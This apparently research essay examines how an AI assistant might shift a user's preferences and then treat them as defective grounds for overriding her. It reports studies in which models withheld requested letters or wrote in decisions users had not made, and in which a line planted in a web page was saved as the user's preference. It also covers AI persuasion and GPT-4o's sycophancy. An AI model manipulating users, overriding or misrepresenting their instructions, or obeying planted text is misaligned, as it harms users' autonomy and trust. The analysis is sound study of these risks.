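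Khader has a further reason to prefer a test based on well-being. In *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* (2009), she argues that tests of autonomy pick out the wrong cases, and that identifying adaptive preferences takes a theory of the good. In *Adaptive Preferences*, she adds that treating such preferences as failures of autonomy is especially likely to make outsiders discount what deprived people say about their own lives. The drawback of her approach is that somebody has to define flourishing. She keeps the notion vague and basic so that people from different cultures can agree on it, but the vaguer it is, the less it helps in judging a preference about a trip to see one's sister.

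Most of these theorists weren't trying to decide when to overrule someone. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* distinguishes preferences that are a bad guide to a person's interests from those that are a bad guide to what justice owes her. A malnourished widow who gives her food to her children may be acting rationally, given her circumstances and how much she cares about them, but her contentment is no reason to give healthcare to others instead of her. The paper adds that capability theorists are unlikely to force anyone to use a capability, because most consider that counterproductive or an unacceptable violation of autonomy. Breakey similarly holds that adaptive preferences give people genuine reasons to grant or refuse consent to what happens to them, even if they are poor grounds for distributing opportunities to others.

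Using this literature's idea of a defective preference in a welfare rule therefore doesn't give a system permission to override such preferences. If Maya's company were deciding whether to offer its users cheap flights, it might reasonably ignore that she no longer wants one, and she would still be free to stay at home.

### What the person would endorse

Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences with a test that relies more on the person's own judgment. As Breakey reports it, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. Whether she could autonomously keep the preference matters more to Bruckner than whether she acquired it autonomously. Breakey illustrates the difference with Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from it. As an adult, free of them, she loves the game. Banning her from the court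 would harm her, despite the ugly origin of her preference.

We can apply this to Maya by requiring that she first learn the history. Someone tells her that the company scores the assistant on savings growth, and that the assistant called travel a waste whenever the subject came up. She might answer that it was right anyway, and that she likes having money in the bank. Then the preference passes, however it began. Or she might be furious and book a flight, in which case she has dropped the preference herself and nobody needs to override it.

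This seems the most attractive test for an assistant to use, because Maya can apply it herself. Its well-known weakness is that the process that formed a preference may also have shaped the person's judgment of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the Deferential Wife, who wholeheartedly endorses wearing what her husband likes, moving wherever his job takes him, and counting her own interests as less important than his. Some feminist philosophers deny that she is autonomous, because the habit of deferring has shaped the self that does the endorsing. Others, such as Marilyn Friedman, allow that even a woman who stays with an abusive partner could be autonomous if she has reflected critically and rejected the alternatives. Similarly, after ten months with the assistant, Maya may judge how her preference formed by a standard of thrift that she acquired in the same process.

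A system must also decide how much reflection to require. People who reflect too little will endorse preferences that contradict one another, but requiring full information about every alternative would disqualify everyone, because nobody has it. Bruckner's test also concerns what a person *would* say, so an assistant could claim to have applied it by predicting Maya's answer without speaking to her. It would do better to ask her, because her real answer can contradict its prediction.

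### Why a test by origin condemns too much

Adjusting to circumstances is often sensible. Breakey defends what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, in which people give up a desire because it makes them unhappy. Wanting something she can't have brings a person anxiety and then disappointment, and the wanting itself can hurt. Pursuing it also takes time and money away from things she could have. Giving up the desire can also make her freer, since wanting something that only somebody else can grant puts her in that person's power. Elster himself made an exception for people who deliberately reshape their desires. Breakey thinks the exception should be much wider and cover anyone who tells herself to get over an old lover or burns the photographs.

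*What are Adaptive Preferences?* notes that all our preferences are in a sense adaptive, because we form them with some idea of what is available and what we are capable of. A test that classified every preference formed this way as defective would therefore classify all our preferences as defective.

For an AI assistant, the problem gets worse with time. Suppose that in any given week there is a 5% chance that the assistant makes a remark which leaves some mark on a particular preference of Maya's, and that the weeks are independent. The chance that it has influenced that preference at least once after $n$ weeks is

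$$1 - 0.95^{n}$$

This comes to 89% after 43 weeks, or about ten months, and 99.5% after two years. The 5% is invented, but any steady chance of influence approaches certainty over time. An assistant that treats its own influence as a defect will eventually find a defect in almost everything Maya wants, including her taste in coffee and her plans for retirement.

The system can't act on every finding that a preference is defective, so it has to choose which to pursue, and the test doesn't cover that choice. An assistant scored on how much its user saves has a reason to question her wish for a new coat and leave her pension preferences alone, even though it influenced both. Each finding would be correct by the test, but the choice of which to pursue would still serve the assistant's score.

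Developers could instead count only influence above some size. Kanwal and Tran take this approach in their proposal to limit preference shifts. They stress that change is natural and that the concern is with large or rapid shifts, especially those that leave the person worse off. This would exclude the coffee example. But the size of a shift doesn't distinguish manipulation from learning. If the assistant tells Maya that her airline has gone bankrupt, her plans will change completely within a minute, while ten months of quiet discouragement might never exceed a weekly limit. Considering whether she ends up worse off would help, but the assistant would then need a view of what is good for her.

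### How active the person was

More recently, people working on AI alignment have proposed judging a preference change by how far the person directed it and whether she could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. Under this standard, which can be met to different degrees, a change that meets it is legitimate whatever values result. The standard concerns how the change happened, so nobody has to decide whether thrift is better than travel.

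Suppose Maya had decided in January to learn to live on less, and had asked the assistant to criticise every expensive plan. Her new indifference to travel would be something she had worked towards. Now suppose the assistant had hidden her sister's messages and shown her false fares until she gave up. She would have had no chance to steer how her preference changed. The actual case falls somewhere between these two, because she never asked for the remarks, but the assistant made them openly and she could have muted it at any time.

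This approach handles the coffee and the pension better than a test by origin does, because an influence that Maya noticed and could have resisted doesn't automatically count against what she wants now. The approach also counts against the takeover. In November Maya could still have changed her mind about travel and paid for a trip. Once the assistant runs the budget, she can change her mind but can't act on it, so the override takes away more of her control than the influence did. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes the related point that what matters includes the ability to refuse, to leave and to revise one's own ends, and it warns of AI delegates that pursue a person's stated objective while narrowing her capacity to revise it.

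Critics of the proposal have pointed to cases that it handles badly. People absorb the values of almost any group they join, usually without deciding to, and nobody thinks this is generally sinister. Taking a medicine voluntarily may not be enough to make its effects on someone's values legitimate if she didn't know about them. Consent at each step doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose someone is paid a fortune for each pill she takes, and each pill makes her slightly more willing to do harm, and therefore slightly more willing to take the next one. She takes every pill voluntarily, but she may end up as someone who would have horrified her at the start.

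Control can also be unnecessary. Someone might sensibly commit to a change that she can't stop halfway, and be glad of it both before and after. The reply is that a strict standard will block some good changes, but is worth keeping because it also blocks much worse ones. That is a reasonable policy for deciding what an assistant may do to its user, but it is less reasonable for deciding whether a preference is defective. If Maya is glad to have a preference, discounting it because she acquired it passively would be another thing done to her without her say.

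### Why watching the user isn't enough

Perhaps an assistant with enough data could skip the philosophy and work out from Maya's behaviour what she really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why it can't. They describe a person by two things, a reward function $R$, which states what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all of her biases and mistakes. Together these produce her policy $\pi$, the full pattern of what she does in every situation:

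$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the person's policy, $\pi$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, since one can always define a planner that produces $\pi$ regardless of what the person wants. More data doesn't help, because this holds even if the observer knows the policy perfectly. Asking Maya doesn't help either, because her answers are also behaviour, and an account of her mistakes can include mistakes about herself.

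Maya chose travel in January and savings in November. Here are five accounts of her that predict exactly those choices.

| Account | What she wants | How she chooses | The November choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed mind | Travel in January, savings in November | Well | Correct |
| Swayed | Travel all year | Well, until months of criticism wear her down | A mistake |
| Reformed | Savings all year | Impulsively in January, well by November | Correct |
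| Contrary | Savings in January, travel in November | As badly as possible | A mistake |
| Habit | Nothing in particular | By fixed routine | Neither |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out "contrary" and "habit", which most people would reject immediately. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any account has to contain enough information to reproduce everything the person does, so it can't be much shorter than a description of her behaviour. "Changed mind", "contrary" and "habit" correspond to three constructions in the paper that are barely longer than that description. An account that a thoughtful friend would recognise is longer, because it has to spell out her wants and her biases separately. In another account of about the same length as the friend's, she wants the exact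 opposite and her planner is reversed to match.

This part of the argument is less exact than the one-line proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the friend's account was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the claim to "reasonable" languages, and admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

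Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that if an observer can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. (Regret is the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved.) An assistant in this position could seriously harm Maya while still predicting her behaviour perfectly.

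The observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about people's wants or their reasoning that observation can't supply. Some are easy to accept, such as the assumption that people don't systematically choose the opposite of what they want, which rules out "contrary". But we can't decide between "changed mind", "swayed" and "reformed" with an assumption that mild, and these are the ones that matter. "Swayed" supports rebooking the trip, "changed mind" supports leaving Maya alone, and "reformed" lets the assistant take credit for her progress.

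The same difficulty affects attempts to detect manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent may be manipulating people or overriding their preferences when it pushes them into situations where they act very badly by the standard of their own reward function. The assistant did this to Maya if she was swayed but did the reverse if she reformed, so it can't use the definition to check its own conduct until it has decided what she wanted.

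### One structure, two stories

The two-state examples of Bob and the exercising user already showed that a harmful influence and a welcome one can share the same mathematics. Carroll and colleagues give the underlying condition a name, normative ambiguity. Let $\Theta$ be the set of mental states that a person could come to be in, and let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total value of a system's policy $\pi$, with every step judged as she would judge it in state $\theta$. Her situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy $\pi$ satisfies

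$$V_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_\theta(\pi') \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

In words, there is nothing the system could do that every possible version of the person would rank as best.

The assistant needs to judge whether a preference is defective only where January Maya and November Maya disagree. Both want the rent paid on time, for example, so on that matter the assistant can serve both without deciding which to believe.

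When they disagree, the formal description may not show which preference is defective. Suppose a person has two states, wanting to travel and wanting to save, and an assistant's remarks can move them from the first to the second. In one story, the person is Maya, who loses touch with her sister as a result. In another, it is a man who has been borrowing money for holidays since his divorce and finally stops because his assistant keeps mentioning the interest. The states, actions and numbers can be identical in both stories. Most people would judge Maya healthier in the first state and the man healthier in the second, because of the sister and the divorce, which are not in the model.

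A richer model might include debts, family ties and how the user felt about them. But someone would then have to decide how much each counts, and Carroll and colleagues maintain that adding the person's mental state to the description of the world doesn't settle whose evaluation to use. They also warn that a wrong choice can give a system an incentive to push people towards the reward functions it favours. If a welfare rule treats thrifty users as reliable and spendthrift ones as confused, an assistant can increase the number of users it records as reliable by making users thrifty.

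A defect judgement therefore rests on assumptions that developers wrote into the system or that it picked up in training. Such judgements aren't always arbitrary. As Armstrong and Mindermann observe, people constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Carroll and colleagues are similarly cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves. But agreement is easiest in extreme cases, such as a kidnap victim who has grown fond of her captor. Even feminist philosophers disagree about women who stay in abusive marriages, and a cancelled trip is much weaker evidence of a defect. When Maya's assistant judges her preference defective, it relies largely on somebody's view of how often a woman should see her sister.

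## How much of the loop can be seen in today's AI systems?

Researchers have measured influence much more often than defect judgements or overrides, and most of that work is about political persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People in the UK rated their agreement with a statement, talked to a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. According to the paper's preprint, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message written by an AI. The gap was 2.94 percentage points, which implies that the conversation moved people by about 10 points and the message by about 7. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

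Less of the effect remains over longer periods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) included a test of Claude Opus 4.6 against professional charity canvassers. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision made about four and a half months after the conversation. However, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable immediate effects on political behaviour.

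These were single conversations in which the AI set out to persuade, whereas Maya's assistant made passing remarks for ten months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to Maya's case. They built a chatbot, gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it, and divided them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). Another group had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations. On a hypothetical ballot, these effects correspond to shifting 1% and 21% of votes, respectively.

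Velez and colleagues attribute the small effect to the chatbot having few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen it do so. The share reached 60% by the end, but only after the team added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Few chances can't fully explain the small effect, because even if all of it came from that 60%, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them, a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A few passing remarks seem to have little effect even when people see them.

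A budgeting assistant has far more chances to influence its user's views on spending, because the user is already there to discuss it. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which they instructed to present it favourably to some of them. Those people's views moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later. This is probably a better guide to Maya's case than the main result, although no such experiment has lasted ten months.

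### From beliefs to preferences

A change in someone's political attitude may be only a change in belief. If a chatbot convinces a voter that basic income would cost less than she thought, she may start to support it while wanting the same things as before. The loop requires a change in what she wants, and there is less evidence of that.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose to discuss personal matters with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). Among participants told to discuss personal topics with ChatGPT, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, but it barely changed among those who discussed impersonal topics.

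Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, one with GPT-4o and one with Claude Opus 4.6. Participants described an emotional experience for five minutes to either an AI or a stranger, both instructed to be supportive. The AI didn't argue for anything, but afterwards 70.1% of those who had talked to it would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

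Some of this may be learning. People who had wanted to talk to a human but got the AI thought much more highly of its emotional support afterward. Someone who finds a chatbot more supportive than she expected has a decent reason to use it again. The trial also measured only what people said they would choose, so it doesn't show whether they stopped calling their friends.

Moral judgements are closer to values, but the evidence on them is thinner. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale and then discuss some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 for acts that people had judged leniently, and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 for acts they had judged harshly. Both changes were still there two weeks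 later among the 47 people who returned.

However, the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people repeat them. The control ratings averaged 5.4, so they had little room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but the study needs repeating with more people. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, although the ratings straight after the conversation did not differ significantly from those at the end.

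*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) studied 200 adults who wrote advice on other people's dilemmas, most of them after talking one dilemma through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The conversation temporarily shifted the values they reported towards personal concerns, even though nobody was trying to persuade them.

### Handing judgement to an AI in everyday use

*Who's in Charge?*, led by researchers at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of risk. A conversation has potential for reality distortion if it could leave the user with false beliefs. It has potential for value judgement distortion if the user hands moral judgements to the AI, and for action distortion if she hands it decisions or actions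 that depend on her values.

Value judgement distortion mostly involved Claude judging people's character. In a typical group of severe cases, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner loved them. Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, without helping them work out what they wanted from a relationship. Users sought such judgements in nearly all moderate and severe cases and seldom objected to them.

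In cases of action distortion, Claude often wrote complete messages for users to send to partners, relatives or employers. One group of users came back for each new message in a romantic exchange, and Claude chose the wording and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending it.

Severe cases were rare. *Who's in Charge?* found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were less common, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or society, and under 1% of those on software.

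These figures count opportunities for distortion. The researchers also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, or about 270. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude said "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs kept them.

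The researchers found no confirmed case of value judgement distortion, the category closest to a preference shift. But their method could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Maya wouldn't report one in November, because she is content with her savings. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow anyone's wishes from January to November.

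The study found a possible incentive for influence. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average in conversations showing that someone's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. Training a model on the first kind of rating could reward it for taking over people's judgement. The researchers tested this with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like and is used to guide training. When they used it to select among Claude's answers, the share of disempowering ones hardly rose or fell.

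### Overriding the user's latest instruction

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied what models do when a user changes direction. Six models each spent ten rounds discussing with a simulated executive whether removing an employee called Alex had been right. The executive then asked for a letter that went against the conversation, such as an offer to reinstate Alex after ten rounds in favour of the removal. In a second scenario, a founder discussed taking a company public, then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board.

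| Model | Alex letters delivered (of 45) | Founder's decision carried out (of 15) | Different decision written in | Email withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the founder) | 45 | 0 | 13 | 2 |

When a model "wrote in" a different decision, its email to the board announced a pause or delay instead of a decision to stay private. Even in the Alex scenario, 71 of the 197 delivered letters contained changes nobody had requested, such as an added apology.

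Yang then used an assistant with scripted replies to test how people respond to this. The 360 participants backed a fictional start-up, changed their minds, and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment. For 60 of them, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. Forty-five sent it, and 11 of those 45 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. On average, the 60 felt no more questioned about their decision than participants whose assistant had obeyed.

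The Alex results come close to passing the dependence test. When five of the models received the same requests without the earlier conversation, they delivered all 130 letters, so their resistance depended on that conversation. But the model and the simulated executive had each written half of it, and Yang didn't separate the effects of the two halves. The models may have been holding the executive to what it had said earlier, and would perhaps have resisted just as much if they had said nothing of substance themselves.

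These models also did the reverse of what happens in a self-licensing loop. They defended a position they had helped to build against a new wish, whereas in the loop the system has produced the new wish. Maya's assistant would be doing what these models did if it talked her out of travelling for ten months and then refused to book a flight when she changed her mind.

One detail does resemble a defect judgement. Kimi delivered 8 of 15 letters when the executive had been firm throughout, but only 4 of 15 when the executive had wavered before returning to its original view. Claude and GLM showed slight differences in the same direction. If a model treats hesitation as a reason to discount a request, an assistant that makes its user hesitate also gives itself a reason to resist her.

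### Acting on a stored belief about the user

An assistant with a memory can also override people by leaving things out. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave five models 100 everyday questions and varied what each model had stored about the user. In one question, a user with a petrol generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. With only those facts in memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite began with a warning about carbon monoxide. With a stored note that the user wanted short answers and no warnings, it answered "Under an eave or awning."

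When a user asked for a summary of a web page, Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro always saved a line planted in the page's visible text as the user's own preference, though the user had never asked for it. Afterwards, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's left out something critical. Gemini also picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 80% of questions that depended on the user's own priorities, such as which life insurance to buy, and DeepSeek did so in 95%. With neutral memory, models did so in at most 3%. The planted line did not affect GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5.

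Here the system did create its only reason for dropping the warning when it saved the note. But it changed its record of the user, not the user herself. It also claimed to be following her wishes, so this is more like preference laundering than an override, except that the planted preference existed only in the system's memory.

Another of Cahyono's conditions comes closer to a defect judgement. In a chat about something unrelated, such as organising a garage, a user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The models usually stored this as a general trait. For four of the five models, later answers on other subjects left out critical information more often, by 5 to 14 percentage points. Part of that increase came from having had any earlier chat at all, and only DeepSeek's increase was clear after Cahyono allowed for this.

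Some models' reasoning was explicit. When the memory described the user as anxious, DeepSeek decided to withhold specific information because of the user in 61–78% of its reasoning traces, compared with 1% when the memory was neutral. Without asking her, the model judged what she could cope with, and that changes what she gets to decide. But it based this judgement on her remark and had done nothing to make her anxious.

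Models may discount a user's wish even with no earlier interaction with the user. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) presented 25 models with simulated users who held odd values, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, and faced a choice between that value and something conventional like money. The models averaged 42.1% for respecting the value instead of steering the user towards the conventional benefit, and 39.2% on a separate test of leaving important life decisions to the user.

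Anthropic's models had the lowest score of any developer on the first test (25.1%) and the highest on the second (59.5%). A system can therefore be relatively good at leaving the decision to the user while pushing hard to influence the values she will use to make it. The tests used single messages about deliberately strange values, and another model scored the responses, so the results are weak evidence of how an assistant would treat Maya's wish to see her sister. The newest models tested also date from 2025.

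### What developers permit

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave. Under it, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, but also give weight to their long-term flourishing. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy. Claude may decline all or part of a task, but it should do so openly and not pass off something else as what the person requested.

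Under these rules, Claude may tell Maya that it thinks she is neglecting her sister, but it may not secretly rebook the trip. Writing a different decision into the founder's email would also break the rules, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did that in Yang's test. But it tended to withhold letters until the executive explained the change of mind, which is harder to reconcile with respect for people's own decisions.

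The standard of what someone would endorse on reflection is Bruckner's test in another setting. It applies the same way whether Claude or someone else caused the reliance.

OpenAI restructured its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. It now starts from faithfulness to what people intend, alongside values that include human agency and care, and it treats a person's instructions as normally the best evidence of what they value. That gives the model a strong reason to do as Maya asks. But "normally" allows exceptions, and a wish that seems unhealthy or unreflective is an obvious candidate. How broad the exceptions are in practice depends on how OpenAI trains its models to judge such cases.

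### The case of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and many people grew fond of it. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. When the company launched GPT-5 that August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many users protested that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days.

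By then OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Subscribers soon complained that ChatGPT was switching them from GPT-4o to another model in the middle of emotional conversations. In October the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million users at the time. It considered attachment unhealthy when it interfered with someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on the grounds that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

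The product probably influenced what its users wanted. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o was one of the two models that made people more willing to confide in an AI after five minutes. In their month-long trial, people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer AI afterwards, though this is only a correlation. OpenAI made the defect judgement when it described some attachment as unhealthy. The rerouting was an override because it went against the user's choice of model and was done for the user's own good. The retirement is a doubtful case because the company justified it by low use, not by anyone's welfare.

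The result of the dependence test varies by user. If someone was in acute distress after a bereavement, OpenAI would have had grounds for rerouting however GPT-4o had behaved, so there was no loop. If someone had come to depend on the model because it flattered her and was always available, OpenAI might never have had those grounds with a less flattering model. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many of the rerouted conversations were of each kind, and OpenAI may not know either.

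On a favourable reading, OpenAI found that its product was harming some people and corrected it. If the company had kept a flattering model because users had become attached to it, the harm would have become a reason not to correct the model. OpenAI also published its estimates and restored the model for six months when people objected.

On a less favourable reading, OpenAI sold people a warm companion, benefited from their subscriptions, and then discounted their wish to keep it because they had become too fond of it. It gave them its own newer model instead, which makes this a substituting override, since switching someone to GPT-5 doesn't return her to the friends she might have confided in before. Both readings can be true of the same decision, and they differ mostly over whether OpenAI was entitled to make it alone.

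In either case, people at OpenAI, not GPT-4o, made the defect judgement that users were too attached to the model. Software selected which messages to reroute, using a standard OpenAI had written. If this was a loop, it involved both the company and its product, so a test of the model alone would have missed it.

### Has anyone observed the whole loop?

No study has followed a single system through all three links. There is strong evidence that conversational AI can change people's attitudes, more limited evidence that it can change their preferences, and good evidence that some models override instructions in controlled tests. Defect judgements are the least studied link. Models do infer what users can handle or really intend, but no study has shown a model discounting a preference because the model itself had influenced it.

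To test for this directly, researchers could have an assistant talk one group of users out of something they wanted, avoid the subject with another group, and then give the assistant a welfare rule like the one in Maya's budgeting app. If the assistant took over more often in the first group, and cited the preferences it had shifted as its reason, that would be a self-licensing loop.

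## May a system ever rely on a defect it caused?

Courts have long dealt with people who create the grounds they later rely on, such as a man who provokes a fight and then claims he killed in self-defence. Maya's assistant does something similar when it talks her out of travelling and then cites her indifference to travel as a reason to run her budget. An obvious remedy is a no-reliance rule, which forbids a system from citing a defect it caused as a ground for overriding the user. American judges have considered several such rules for the police and rejected all but the narrowest. Criminal law scholars disagree about whether these rules make sense for anyone.

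### When the police create the emergency

American police normally need a warrant to enter a home, but they may go in without one in an emergency, such as to stop someone destroying evidence. In the US Supreme Court case *Kentucky v. King* (2011), the police had caused the emergency themselves. Officers in Lexington followed a suspected drug dealer into an apartment building and lost him near two doors. He had gone through the one on the right, but they smelled marijuana at the one on the left, so they banged on it and shouted that they were police. When they heard movement inside, they concluded that someone was about to destroy evidence and kicked the door in. They found drugs, and a court sentenced Hollis King, one of the three people inside, to 11 years in prison.

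If causing the emergency were enough to disqualify the police, they could hardly ever use the exception, because people who destroy drugs usually do it for fear of the police. Lower courts had therefore required more than causation. The Supreme Court rejected four of their tests and one that King's side proposed.

| The police lose the exception if they... | The Court's objection | The same test for Maya's assistant |
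|---|---|---|
| created the emergency in bad faith, to avoid needing a warrant | Courts should judge the objective circumstances, not an officer's motive | Did it disparage travel in order to take over her budget? |
| could reasonably have foreseen it | Nobody could say how likely the emergency had to be | Could its developers have predicted that users would lose interest in travel? |
| had the evidence and time to get a warrant, but knocked instead | Police may have good reasons to talk to people or gather more evidence first | Could it have asked Maya in January for authority over her budget? |
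| departed from good police practice | Officers would get no clear guidance, and judges would be running police work | Did it behave differently from a good financial adviser? |
| made people think that entry was imminent and inevitable (King's test) | The answer would depend on tone of voice and how hard they knocked | Did its tone make cancelling feel like the only option? |

The Court instead allowed the police to rely on an emergency unless they created it by violating or threatening to violate the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. Officers who knock are doing what any private citizen may do, and the people inside are free not to answer. The Court assumed that the emergency was real and left Kentucky's courts to decide whether the noises were good enough evidence of one.

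Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, would have required the emergency to exist before the police arrived. Nothing suggested that anyone inside was worried before the officers knocked, and the police could have guarded the door while they applied for a warrant.

Maya's assistant would probably pass the majority's test, since calling travel a waste is legal. But the majority's reasons fit her case poorly. The people in the apartment could have ignored the knock, and the emergency arose because they apparently chose to destroy evidence of a crime. Maya did nothing wrong by changing her mind. The police also had to act within minutes or lose the evidence, whereas nobody loses anything if the assistant waits and talks to her. Ginsburg's version fits better because it would require a ground that existed before the assistant began talking about waste.

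The Court's objection to tests of motive does carry over, because an assistant's intent is so hard to establish.

*County of Los Angeles v. Mendez* (2017) concerned a police shooting. According to SCOTUSblog, a federal appeals court had treated an otherwise reasonable use of force as unreasonable if the officer intentionally or recklessly provoked the violence through a separate Fourth Amendment violation. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this "provocation rule." The victims could still seek compensation for injuries caused by the earlier violation, a warrantless entry, according to Justia. By analogy, the assistant's influence wouldn't invalidate the takeover of Maya's budget, but the company might owe her for what the influence led to.

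*Barnes v. Felix* (2025) concerned a Texas officer who stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes's car began to move, the officer jumped onto the doorsill. Two seconds later he fired the first of two shots, and Barnes died. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when the officer was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for his life. The Supreme Court unanimously held that courts must also consider the events leading up to a shooting, with no time limit. But it expressly left open how to count an officer's own part in creating the danger, in this case by jumping onto the car.

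A court that considers the history may still reach the same result as one that ignores it. Judge Higginbotham had to apply the two-second rule in 2024, and wrote then that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he could have considered the whole encounter. When *Barnes v. Felix* came back, he considered the whole encounter and found the shooting reasonable (Higginbotham, 2025). His opinion also lists other appeals courts' approaches. One court may find deadly force excessive if the officer unreasonably moved into danger, while another treats the officer's part in creating the danger as irrelevant.

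A reviewer who looks only at November will see that Maya has lost interest in travel and that the welfare rule seems to fit her. By the reasoning in *Barnes*, the reviewer should also read the previous ten months of conversations, so the company would have to keep them. But the case gives no guidance on how much the remarks about waste should count.

### Removing the defence or punishing the earlier act

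In *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, Robinson (1985) discusses a camper whose vehicle's defective muffler starts a forest fire that threatens a town. The camper burns someone else's field to make a firebreak. Burning the field would normally be arson, but the law gives people a defence when they do harm to prevent a greater one. The question is whether the camper should lose that defence because he caused the fire.

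Robinson found that some American states would deny the defence even to a blameless camper. He objects that this camper is no guiltier than a stranger who burns the same field. Other states deny the defence only to someone at fault, but it is unclear what the fault must relate to. The camper may have been careless about the muffler without any reason to expect sparks, a forest fire, a danger to the town or a need to burn the field. These laws also treat a careless camper like one who starts the forest fire on purpose, since both would be guilty of intentional arson.

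Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, a careless camper loses the defence only against charges for which carelessness is enough to convict. But the rule doesn't mention people who create the danger deliberately, and Robinson points out that they therefore seem to keep the defence.

Robinson would let the camper keep the defence for burning the field but would punish him for starting the fire. The punishment would depend on what he intended or risked when he started it. If he started the fire to get an excuse for burning his enemy's field, he is guilty of intentionally destroying the field, but the criminal act is starting the fire. If he only knew that he might end up burning the field, he is guilty of recklessly destroying it.

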